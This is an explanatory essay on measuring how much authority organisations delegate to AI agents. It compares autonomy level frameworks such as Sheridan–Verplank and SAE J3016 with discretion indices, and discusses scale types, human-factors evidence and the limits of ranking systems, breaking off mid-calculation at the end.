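# Measuring how much authority people give to AI: autonomy levels and discretion indices compared

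## Authority, autonomy and discretion, and the scales used to measure them

Organisations increasingly give AI agents the authority to act for them. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that carries out requests using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Researchers use level frameworks and indices to measure how much authority an agent has. A level framework is a short, ordered set of described categories, like the levels of driving automation, and an assessor assigns each system to one category. An index is a single number that an assessor calculates from several observations by a fixed rule. The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) used an index in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* to score how much room for choice US statutes leave to the executive branch.

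An insurer or a regulator may want to know which of two organisations has given its AI agent more authority. Sometimes the answer is obvious. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several organisations with safety-critical products confined AI to completing code inside components that humans had defined. Another organisation let agents help write requirements, code and tests, and even analyse legal documents, while humans mostly oversaw the work.

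Other respondents described arrangements that are harder to rank. One organisation used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old software, and gave them high authority over integration but left high-stakes architectural decisions to humans. A respondent from the car industry reported that AI had low authority over system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over reworking code within modules. Ranking such organisations by how much authority they have handed over requires a rule for weighing wide authority in one area against narrow authority in another.

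### Principals, delegation and discretion

A principal is the person or body that hands over authority, and delegation is giving another party the power to make a decision or take an action. Congress is a principal when it lets a federal agency write regulations, and so is a manager who tells an AI agent to book the team's travel. Political scientists call whoever receives the power an "agent", human or not. Security researchers use the word "principal" differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within authorised bounds, counts users, agents and online services all as principals.

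Writers on AI also differ over how much delegation includes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a much wider definition that includes responsibility, accountability, clear roles and ways of establishing trust between the parties. The narrow definition is more useful for comparing two agents, because a company can give an agent very wide powers and still keep all the accountability.

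Discretion is how much choice a party has in using a power it has been given, after accounting for the limits on that power. Epstein and O'Halloran illustrate it with the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene into the Act, the Secretary of Labor would still have had a standard to implement, but almost no choice about it. A statute can also allow choice within bounds, for example by letting an agency set farm price supports between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price. Epstein and O'Halloran see a continuum between a law that settles everything and a law that settles nothing, and Congress picks different points on it for different subjects. It writes tax law in great detail but is much more willing to leave airline safety to the executive.

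Vague instructions also increase discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran mention statutes whose guidance is so broad that it hardly constrains the executive. *Babysitting AI Agents* similarly notes that people instruct agents in loose everyday language, which the agents have to interpret. A user who types "sort out my inbox" delegates more than one who asks for the newsletters to be put in a separate folder, even if both give the agent the same access to their mail.

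Principals accept discretion because the agent has expertise or time that they lack, but the same advantage makes the agent hard to check on. Delegating more lets the principal benefit from more of the agent's knowledge, but it also raises the risk of results the principal doesn't want. This tradeoff is the core of the principal–agent problem.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to operate without human involvement. This definition is adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which refers to "user" involvement because one AI agent can be the user of another. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. An agent that does very well on benchmarks has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much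 weaker agent can run by itself on a simple, well-defined job.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as which decisions an agent is allowed to make, and autonomy as how independently it carries them out in practice. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a property of the design. An agent's autonomy in practice can differ from its design, for example when a developer builds it to run alone but its users watch every step.

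Trumpler and colleagues tested an autonomy score in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain whose tiers order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between autonomy and a tier's costs. Higher autonomy helped the upstream tiers and harmed those downstream. They conclude that autonomy and capability are independent dimensions. The evidence is indirect because a tier's costs depend partly on what the other tiers order, but it counts against treating a high autonomy score as a sign of a better agent.

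Feng and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's agency, meaning its capacity to carry out intentional actions, from its autonomy. They describe one agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. It runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. A second agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues, so it has more agency and less autonomy. If one organisation runs the first agent and another runs the second, ranking them by their agents' powers gives the opposite order from ranking them by autonomy, which makes the organisations difficult to compare.

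Even the ranking by powers needs care, because a list of an agent's tools can overstate its powers. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do. An agent might have an e-mail tool but also a standing order never to write to anyone outside the company.

### The three parts of a grant of authority

A grant of authority includes the decisions the principal hands over and the limits attached to them, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. It also covers when a human can step in, whether to approve an action beforehand or to stop it halfway.

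Zhou and Zhang's vocabulary fits this division closely. In their terms, a grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, passes the draft to review and sends the final version to a designated recipient. Permission to read a record does not include permission to transmit it, so the assistant needs separate permission to process the records with a hosted service rather than locally, because the service would receive the data. An approval can also lapse while the message is queued, for instance because the recipient's contact details have changed.

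Epstein and O'Halloran make much the same distinction for statutes, separating the authority that Congress delegates from the controls on its use. They sort the controls by timing. Congress sets ex ante controls, such as the procedures an agency must follow or the criteria it must consider, when it drafts the law. Ongoing controls, such as congressional oversight and judicial review, operate afterwards. These are the nearest counterpart to a human's ability to step in while an AI agent works, although a user can step in with one click and a court may take years.

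Regulators have begun to list some of these parts separately. The EU AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools as separate criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In Singapore, IMDA, the government's infocomm and media authority, traces the risk of an agent's actions to factors that include their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Some of the categories overlap. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, groups autonomy with access to tools and data under agents' powers, and puts checkpoints for human approval under another heading. A duty to obtain approval both limits an agent and gives a human a chance to step in, so an assessor who counts limits and interventions separately should avoid counting it twice.

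*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) combines the parts in one formal object, the delegation envelope. It is the set of actions that satisfy four conditions, which concern meaning, evidence, procedure and the institution. Inside the envelope the agent may act by itself, at the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. Since it is often uncertain whether the conditions hold, a second version of the envelope admits an action *a* when

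Pr(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Take a threshold of 0.9 for filing a document and 0.99 for a bank transfer. If the probability that the conditions hold is 0.95 in both cases, the agent may file the document but may not make the transfer on its own.

Once the parts of authority are separated, some comparisons need no scale. If one organisation has handed over every decision that another has, plus several more, with fewer limits and fewer chances for a human to intervene, it has handed over more authority. The calculator agent and the many-tool agent can't be ranked this way. Ranking them requires deciding how much unsupervised running makes up for having fewer tools. The category descriptions set that trade-off in a level framework, and the formula sets it in an index.

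### What the numbers on a scale mean

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is still the usual starting point for what such numbers can mean. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens, a psychologist, replied that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things by a rule, and that the rule determines the kind of measurement. By this standard, assigning an agent an autonomy level and calculating its discretion index are both measurement. Stevens distinguished the kinds of measurement by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

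On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. Stevens's example is the numbering of football players. A register that labels customer-service agents 1 and coding agents 2 would be another. Any other numbers would work as well, as long as no two classes share one.

An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the distances between them. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal. So are street numbers, which appear in a later table by Stevens reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. Number 40 is further along the street than number 20, but perhaps not twice as far. Any recoding that keeps the order keeps all the information in the scale. Formally, according to Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, if *s*(*i*) is the number given to item *i*, a recoding *f* is permissible when *s*(*i*) > *s*(*j*) if and only if *f*(*s*(*i*))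 > *f*(*s*(*j*)).

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Only recodings of the form *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, preserve this, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, and only multiplication by a positive constant, such as converting feet to inches, preserves ratios. Length, weight and counts are all measured on ratio scales.

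Autonomy levels are ordinal. In Feng and colleagues' framework, for instance, the user goes from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5, but the order of these roles does not determine how far apart they are. Averaging levels is therefore unsafe, because the result depends on the numbers used to label them, which are a convention. Suppose one organisation has one agent at level 1 and one at level 5, while a second has two agents at level 3. Both average 3, but this does not show that they have given away equal amounts of authority. The codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 would keep the same order, but the averages would be 5.5 for the first organisation and 3 for the second. With the codes 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the second organisation would have the higher average, 8 against 5.5.

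The median depends less than the mean on which numbers are assigned to the levels. In an organisation with three agents, at levels 1, 2 and 5, the median agent is the one at level 2 under any numbering that keeps the levels in the same order.

Stevens was willing to allow averages of ordinal scores. Most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and he granted that taking their means often led to fruitful results, but he warned that such a mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson report that statisticians have generally gone further and rejected rules that forbid a method because of the scale type. They retell a story Lord published in 1953, in which a professor who controls the football numbers at a university is accused of selling unusually low ones to the freshmen. The numbers are nominal, but a statistician is happy to average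 them because the complaint is about the numbers themselves.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. An auditor who suspects a department of listing its agents too low in the company register can average the entries and compare departments, because the suspicion is about the entries themselves. Measuring how much authority the department has handed over requires knowing how much authority each level adds, which can't be determined from the order of the levels.

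### What an index assumes

An index's values come from observations and a formula rather than arbitrary digits, but they depend on assumptions about what to count and how to weight it. Epstein and O'Halloran calculate their score by taking the delegation ratio, which is the share of a law's provisions that grant discretionary authority, and reducing it to reflect the constraints in the law. A provision is one separately listed rule or grant of power. For an AI agent, the counterpart would be one separately listed type of action in its mandate.

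An office agent's mandate might list five types of action: reading mail, drafting replies, sending them, booking meetings and paying invoices. If the agent may use its own judgement only about meetings and invoices, its delegation ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Another coder who splits the payments into domestic, foreign and recurring ones would count four discretionary items out of seven and get a ratio of 0.57, although the agent's powers are the same.

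The other coder has in effect tripled the weight of payments, because listing one item as three produces the same fraction as multiplying its weight by three. Equal weights are also a choice. They count booking a meeting the same as paying a supplier, and a coder who shares IMDA's concern with reversibility might object, since a meeting is usually easier to cancel than a payment is to recover. Someone also has to decide whether spending caps of $50 and $50,000 count as the same limit.

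Trumpler and colleagues criticise existing autonomy taxonomies for offering only discrete classes and leaving room for the assessor's interpretation, and they propose a continuous score instead. A continuous score can separate two agents that would share a level, but it may still be ordinal, because the step from 0.2 to 0.3 need not represent as much authority as the step from 0.7 to 0.8. Velleman and Wilkinson point out that shares also fit awkwardly into Stevens's scheme, since a fraction bounded by zero and one does not allow even the addition of a constant. A delegation ratio of 0.6 represents exactly twice the share of provisions that a ratio of 0.3 does, but reading it as twice the share of authority assumes that the provisions carry roughly equal amounts of authority.

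## The Sheridan–Verplank scale of automation and its successors

Many frameworks for levels of autonomy descend from a ten-step scale that two MIT engineers, Sheridan and Verplank, devised for underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control unmanned submersibles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms, to search for and recover objects. A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance.

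Human divers were the main alternative, but they were reaching their depth limit, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Teleoperators could go deeper, but they were clumsy and their cameras were of little use in muddy water. The operator of a vehicle without a cable might see only slow-scan video, a series of still pictures sent at intervals. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed drawing the vehicle's predicted movement over the picture. In simulations, this aid gave good control where it was otherwise practically impossible.

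An operator whose view is delayed and unclear has a reason to leave some decisions to an on-site computer. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought in 1978 that nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for such demanding work, and they suggested two compromises. Levels of automation would bring some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Under supervisory control, a human would assign tasks to machines and then monitor them.

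A system that T. L. Brooks was building in the same laboratory divided the work this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program that made the arm grip the nut, rotate it half a turn and pull. If the arm met more force than a threshold the operator had set, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. If it met less, the nut was free, and a second program put it in a box. The computer decided only whether the nut was off. The operator chose the task and could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

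### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages. Later authors usually reprint a condensed list, which Johnson and colleagues adapt from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The account below uses the condensed list, with notes where the older wording matters. As an example, suppose a submersible has found a sunken engine and its arm has to attach a lifting hook.

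At level 1 the computer gives no help. The operator works out where the hook could go, picks a point and starts the arm. At level 2 the computer lists all the possible points, and the operator picks one. At level 3 the computer cuts the list down to a few points, and the operator picks one of those. At level 4 the computer suggests a single point, which the operator can accept or reject.

Below level 5, the computer only advises. At level 5, it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the arm moves unless the operator vetoes the plan within a limited time. If the operator doesn't respond, the job goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

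The operator loses the veto at level 7, where the computer acts and then always informs the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

The condensed wording is looser than the original in at least one place, level 6. In Sheridan and Verplank's version, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list mentions only a restricted time to veto. A system that allows five seconds for a veto fits the condensed level 6 but arguably not the original, which is a large difference when assessing authority.

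Other versions vary more. PetroWiki, an online encyclopaedia for the petroleum industry, prints a "revised" scale in which a machine performs the actual operation even at level 1, after a human has done everything else. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), adds a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do but the human can't veto it. He and his colleagues had found in 1998 that this important case was missing between levels 6 and 7. An assessor who reports that a system is "at level 6" therefore needs to say which list the number comes from.

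### Several variables on one ladder

The original table broke each level into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Breaking down the condensed list similarly makes it easier to see which function changes at each step.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who selects | Who starts the action | Human's say beforehand | What the human learns afterwards |
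|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Human | Complete | Not specified |
| 2 | Computer | Human | Human | Complete | Not specified |
| 3 | Computer, which shortens the list | Human | Human | Choice from the shortlist | Not specified |
| 4 | Computer | Computer suggests, human decides | Human | Free to ignore the suggestion | Not specified |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Must approve | Not specified |
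| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer | May veto in time | Not specified |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | None | Always informed |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | None | Informed on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | None | Informed if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | None | Nothing assured |

The lower levels differ in how much the computer contributes to the choice, levels 5 and 6 in how the human can step in, and levels 7 and above mainly in what the computer reports to the human. A computer at level 9 has no more power over the lifting hook than one at level 7, but its operator knows less about what it did. The table has no column for limits on the computer's authority, such as a maximum load or a spending cap, because none of the ten descriptions depends on them.

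The functions can also combine in ways that the scale leaves out. A designer can require approval, allow a veto or do neither, and can separately have the computer report always, on request, at its own discretion or never. Of these twelve combinations, levels 5 to 10 cover at most six. In one example, Johnson and colleagues combined level 6 with the reporting rule of level 8. They considered this faithful to the original, which had a footnote about other possible variations.

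Mixing variables is a more serious problem if the order of the levels is disputed, and Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are even ordinal. They point out that a computer that filters the options may hold the real power if the human has no other way of finding out what they are, even though getting options looks like a lesser power than selecting one.

Their argument makes the order of levels 3 and 4 disputable. Suppose a level 3 computer finds forty places for the hook and shows three of them to an operator who can't see the engine through the mud. The operator will never consider the other thirty-seven. A level 4 computer recommends one place to an operator with a clear view, who can reject it and use any of the forty. The level 3 computer has more influence over the result, despite its lower level. The order of levels 8 and 9 is open to similar doubt. An operator who doesn't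 know that anything has happened won't ask about it, and so may learn more from a level 9 computer, which can report unprompted, than from a level 8 computer, which reports only when asked.

The meaning of a level also depends on how the assessor defines autonomy. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is the ability to do without outside help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Their example machine at level 6 does all of the task work itself, but only when a human asks. It is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed, though someone could call it semi-autonomous because it is at level six out of ten.

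### One decision at a time

Sheridan and Verplank titled their table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". They meant a level to describe one decision, such as where to put a hook. Researchers later applied the levels to whole systems, and Johnson and colleagues complain that this goes far beyond the original scope. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

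This restriction matters a great deal for AI agents, which take many different steps to carry out a request. An office agent might send meeting invitations and report afterwards, at level 7, but wait for approval before it pays an invoice, at level 5. Each level is fairly clear, but the scale has no rule for combining them into a single level for the agent. Using the highest level would overstate the authority of an agent that only sends invitations by itself, and using the most common level would leave out a power that is rarely used but expensive.

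An autonomy rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides the work. Several cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the race but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Coders who calculate a discretion index face a similar problem when they decide what counts as one provision.

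### From one number to a profile

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed part of this problem by distinguishing four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can have its own level of automation, so a description of a system lists four levels.

A hospital system might monitor a patient's vital signs, alert the nurse to abnormal ones, work out a likely diagnosis and recommend a treatment, while a doctor makes the decision and a nurse gives the drug. Its profile might be high, high, low, manual. A programmable infusion pump that delivers the dose a doctor has entered would be manual, manual, manual, high. On a single scale, both might fall somewhere in the middle. The profiles show that the first system influences what the staff believe about the patient, while the second carries out their decisions.

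The price is that many systems no longer have an order. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the levels of system A on the four functions and *b*₁ to *b*₄ those of system B, A is clearly at least as automated as B when

*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every function *i*.

The hospital system and the pump fail this test in both directions. If each of the four functions had ten levels and systems' levels were random, about 18 percent of pairs would pass in one direction or the other. Pairs of real systems probably pass more often, since designers who automate the action have often automated the earlier functions too. To rank the remaining pairs, an assessor would have to know how many levels of diagnosis are worth one level of action. Adding the four levels has the same problem as averaging them.

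Researchers have sometimes turned the four functions back into a single scale. In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, 72 participants controlled simulated air traffic with an automated collision-detection aid that supported one of the four functions. The experiment treated the functions as levels, with later ones counting as higher. This restores a complete order, but it assumes that a machine that acts is always more automated than one that analyses.

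Johnson and colleagues accept that the functions differ but object that a profile of four separate levels still leaves out how the human and the machine depend on each other. Shneiderman (2020) instead splits the scale into two dimensions, automation and human control. On a single scale, more of one means less of the other, but Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A simple example would be a camera that sets its own focus and exposure but lets the photographer override either.

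### What the levels predict

Human-factors researchers wanted levels mainly to predict how people perform with automation. Besides performance, they usually measure workload and situation awareness, which is roughly how well operators know what is going on in the system they supervise. A common worry is that an operator with little to do loses track of events and can't take over when the automation fails.

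In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) assigned four functions to a human, a computer or both: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. These differ somewhat from the later four. Thirty people then performed a simulated control task under various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

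Performance improved most when the computer implemented the decisions, but only while the system worked normally. After a failure, people who had not been implementing decisions themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the options, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance was only slightly better.

Their result for generating options is a particular problem for a scale that orders levels by amount of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. If sharing a function lies between human and computer control, then performance fell and rose again as automation increased. Renumbering the levels wouldn't remove this dip, because it keeps their order. A level can still describe this arrangement correctly, but "more automation" doesn't predict its effect on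 performance.

A much broader test is the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it automated the same function at a higher level, automated a later function, or both. None of the experiments compared a high level on an early function with a low level on a later one, and the team said it couldn't have ranked such a pair.

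For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if performance is better at every step up in automation and −1 if it is worse at every step. Since tau uses only the order of the levels, it avoids the problem Stevens warned about with averaging them. Averaged over the experiments, tau was 0.51 for routine performance on the main task, so more automation generally went with better results. It was −0.34 for performance after people had to return to manual control, and −0.29 for situation awareness. All three were statistically significant. Workload tended to fall as automation rose, but the tau of −0.24 was not significant.

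The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This is some of the best evidence for the four-function model, because a change in which function the computer performed mattered more than a general move up a scale. It also suggests that a principal should be most careful when giving a computer the authority to select actions.

Individual findings differ a good deal, though. Endsley and Kaber's finding on situation awareness when the computer selected options goes against the average. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They compare those four with their own experiment with licensed nuclear-plant operators in a full simulator.

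The correlation between automation and routine performance was 1 for airline pilots, 0 for air traffic controllers, 0 for nuclear operators, and −0.82 and 0 in two experiments with military personnel. The mean of these five correlations is 0.04, compared with 0.51 in the meta-analysis. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose as their procedures became more automated, and the effect was large.

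Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence that levels predict performance in complex work, though they allow that levels may do so for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. In the professional experiments, however, a zero is weak evidence of no effect. The method ranks two conditions differently only if they differ by a statistically significant amount, so an experiment with few participants can easily give zero. Settling the matter would take larger experiments with professionals. Earlier studies of driving are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found a poorer level of mental workload with partial automation, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

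### The dispute over levels as a design aid

David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, later acknowledged that experiments on levels conflict with one another. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he still defends levels because they are convenient and because human-factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers yet. He wants finer-grained models that would predict more, and he cites the adoption of levels for driving automation as a sign that they are useful. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach. He argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

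Jamieson and Skraaning question how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly. They see no reason why more detail would help, since they suspect the concepts are at fault rather than the data. They also think it is a mistake to keep a faulty theory until a replacement is available, because this discourages people from looking for one.

Much of this argument is about prediction rather than measuring authority. A level could be correct that a computer needs approval before it acts and still be useless for predicting how tired or attentive its operator will be. Poor predictions therefore don't disqualify levels as a measure of authority. Practitioners have also reported some trouble assigning the levels, which is a more serious problem for that use.

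Several airlines' policies at first defined levels of automation on the flight deck as a simple hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that this assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation, without giving it a level.

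Drilling engineers had a similar experience at a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. A software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger reviewed Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's, then asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, had already recommended in 2012 that the department abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy.

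Johnson and colleagues propose that designers list, for each function, what the human and the computer need from each other. To approve an action well, for example, the human needs to see the computer's reasoning and how confident it is. Two systems that wait for approval are both at level 5, even if one displays this information and the other displays only a button. Both operators have the same formal power to refuse, but the second has much less information for deciding whether to use it.

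## How the SAE driving-automation levels are assigned

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the most widely used framework of levels for driving automation. It sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The first edition, in 2014, largely adopted five levels from Germany's highway research institute, BASt, and added a sixth for full automation. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

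SAE wrote the 2021 edition with ISO, the international standards body. ISO has marked its version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, for revision, but the 2021 text is still the published one.

An SAE level describes how a human and a system divide the work of driving for as long as a feature is on, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe a single decision.

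### The driving task, the fallback and the domain

Assigning a level depends on three definitions. The first, the dynamic driving task, is everything someone has to do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users.

Strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to leave, are outside the driving task. SAE International acknowledges that a ride-hailing fleet may automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, but this doesn't affect the level. A taxi dispatched by a human and one dispatched by a computer can both be level 4, although the second taxi's owner has handed over more decisions.

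The fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. A human can continue driving manually or bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A system performs the fallback by bringing the vehicle to such a stop itself. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system that drives well in normal conditions may still need a human when one of its radar sensors fails.

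The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. These can include road type, weather, time of day, speed, geography and road markings, and all the specified conditions must hold for the feature to work as designed. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle restricted to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Such limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but a manufacturer can also set them for business reasons, such as managing its risk, so a domain depends on both what the feature can do and what the manufacturer permits it to do.

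### The sorting questions

An assessor first asks whether the feature performs any part of the driving task on a sustained basis, meaning that it keeps working between events on the road and responds to them. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it intervenes only for a moment, and neither does conventional cruise control, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. A car with only these features is at level 0.

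A qualifying feature is at least level 1 if it controls either steering or speed, and at least level 2 if it controls both at once. It is at least level 3 if it also does all of the watching and responding, and at least level 4 if it performs the fallback as well. If its domain is also unlimited, it is level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
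|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams is at least level 2, because it steers and keeps its distance from the car in front. It is level 2 if the manufacturer expects the driver to keep watching the road, and at least level 3 if the driver may read a book. If it relies on the driver to take over when the jam clears and the car is about to leave the feature's domain, it is level 3. If it can always bring the car to a safe stop by itself, it is level 4. It can't be level 5, because it works only in motorway jams.

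Some level 3 features can pull over by themselves, but only when there is a clear shoulder. Because they cannot always pull over, the driver still has to be available, which keeps them at level 3.

At level 3, the human must be receptive to a request to take over but doesn't have to monitor the driving. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without watching the telephone. After the system asks the human to take over, it keeps driving for at least several seconds. The human must also react to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, but needn't notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. A level 4 system may also ask the person in the driver's seat to take over when the motorway ends, but if that person is asleep, the car stops safely by itself.

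Even level 5 has limits. The system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could within its region of the world, so it may pull over in a white-out snowstorm. A car that can drive on every road in the United States still counts as level 5 if the law is the only reason it can't drive in Canada and Mexico.

### Design intent, fractions and rank

The manufacturer normally assigns a feature's level, using what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. J3016 describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International considers it impossible in practice to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level.

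Poor performance doesn't automatically change a level. A level 5 feature remains level 5 when it encounters a road it can't handle. A driver who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still has the role of taking over, but is failing to perform it. A prototype that its manufacturer intends to be level 4 counts as level 4 even during road tests in which a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary.

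This rule makes sense if a level is a promise about how a feature will work. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, a developer who states a feature's level and domain is promising the public what the feature can do. The rule is less suitable for measuring how much authority someone has handed over at a given moment. The supervised prototype has the same level as a driverless taxi, though the test driver can overrule it at any time. The sleeping driver has in practice left far more to the system than level 3 allows.

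SAE does not allow fractional levels and gives 2.5 and 4.7 as examples of incorrect usage. Calling a very good level 3 feature a "partial" level 4 is also wrong. Each level defines what the driver and the system must each do, and at "level 2.5" it would be unclear whether the driver has to watch the road.

The SAE levels are ordinal with respect to who does the driving, but they carry no information about a system's quality. From level 0 to level 4, each step gives the system another part of the work, and SAE itself describes the distinctions as a "step-wise progression". SAE nevertheless calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", explaining that they imply no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Under Stevens's definition, nominal labels can be swapped without losing information, but swapping levels 2 and 4 would lose the order in which the system takes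 on more of the driving.

### Features, vehicles and domains

An SAE level applies to a feature rather than a vehicle. One car might have level 1 adaptive cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking. It operates at the level of the feature in use, or at level 0 when they are all switched off. Calling it a "level 4 car" would be misleading, since it operates at level 4 only when it parks itself.

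The level number also doesn't specify a feature's domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to operate. SAE International treats the domain as conceptually independent of how work is divided between human and system, but acknowledges that the levels combine the two "for simplicity". To describe a feature at levels 1 to 4 accurately, an assessor must give both its level and its domain, a combination J3016 calls a usage specification.

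J3016 gives less detail on how to describe a domain than on how to divide the work. This fits the committee's general approach. Its chair explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the committee tries to keep J3016 at the level of a "Constitution" and lets other task forces write more specific definitions.

Suppose a town has 1,000 kilometres of road. A level 4 shuttle drives a fixed 3-kilometre route, and a private car has a level 2 feature that works on 800 kilometres. The shuttle's passengers do none of the driving, but the shuttle covers only 0.3 percent of the network. The car's driver can leave steering and speed to the system on 80 percent of the network but has to watch the road the whole time.

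To compare the two, an assessor could count steering and speed control as a share *w* of the driving task, and watching, responding and fallback as the rest. Weighting by road length gives

shuttle: 0.003 × 1 = 0.003

level 2 feature: 0.8 × *w*

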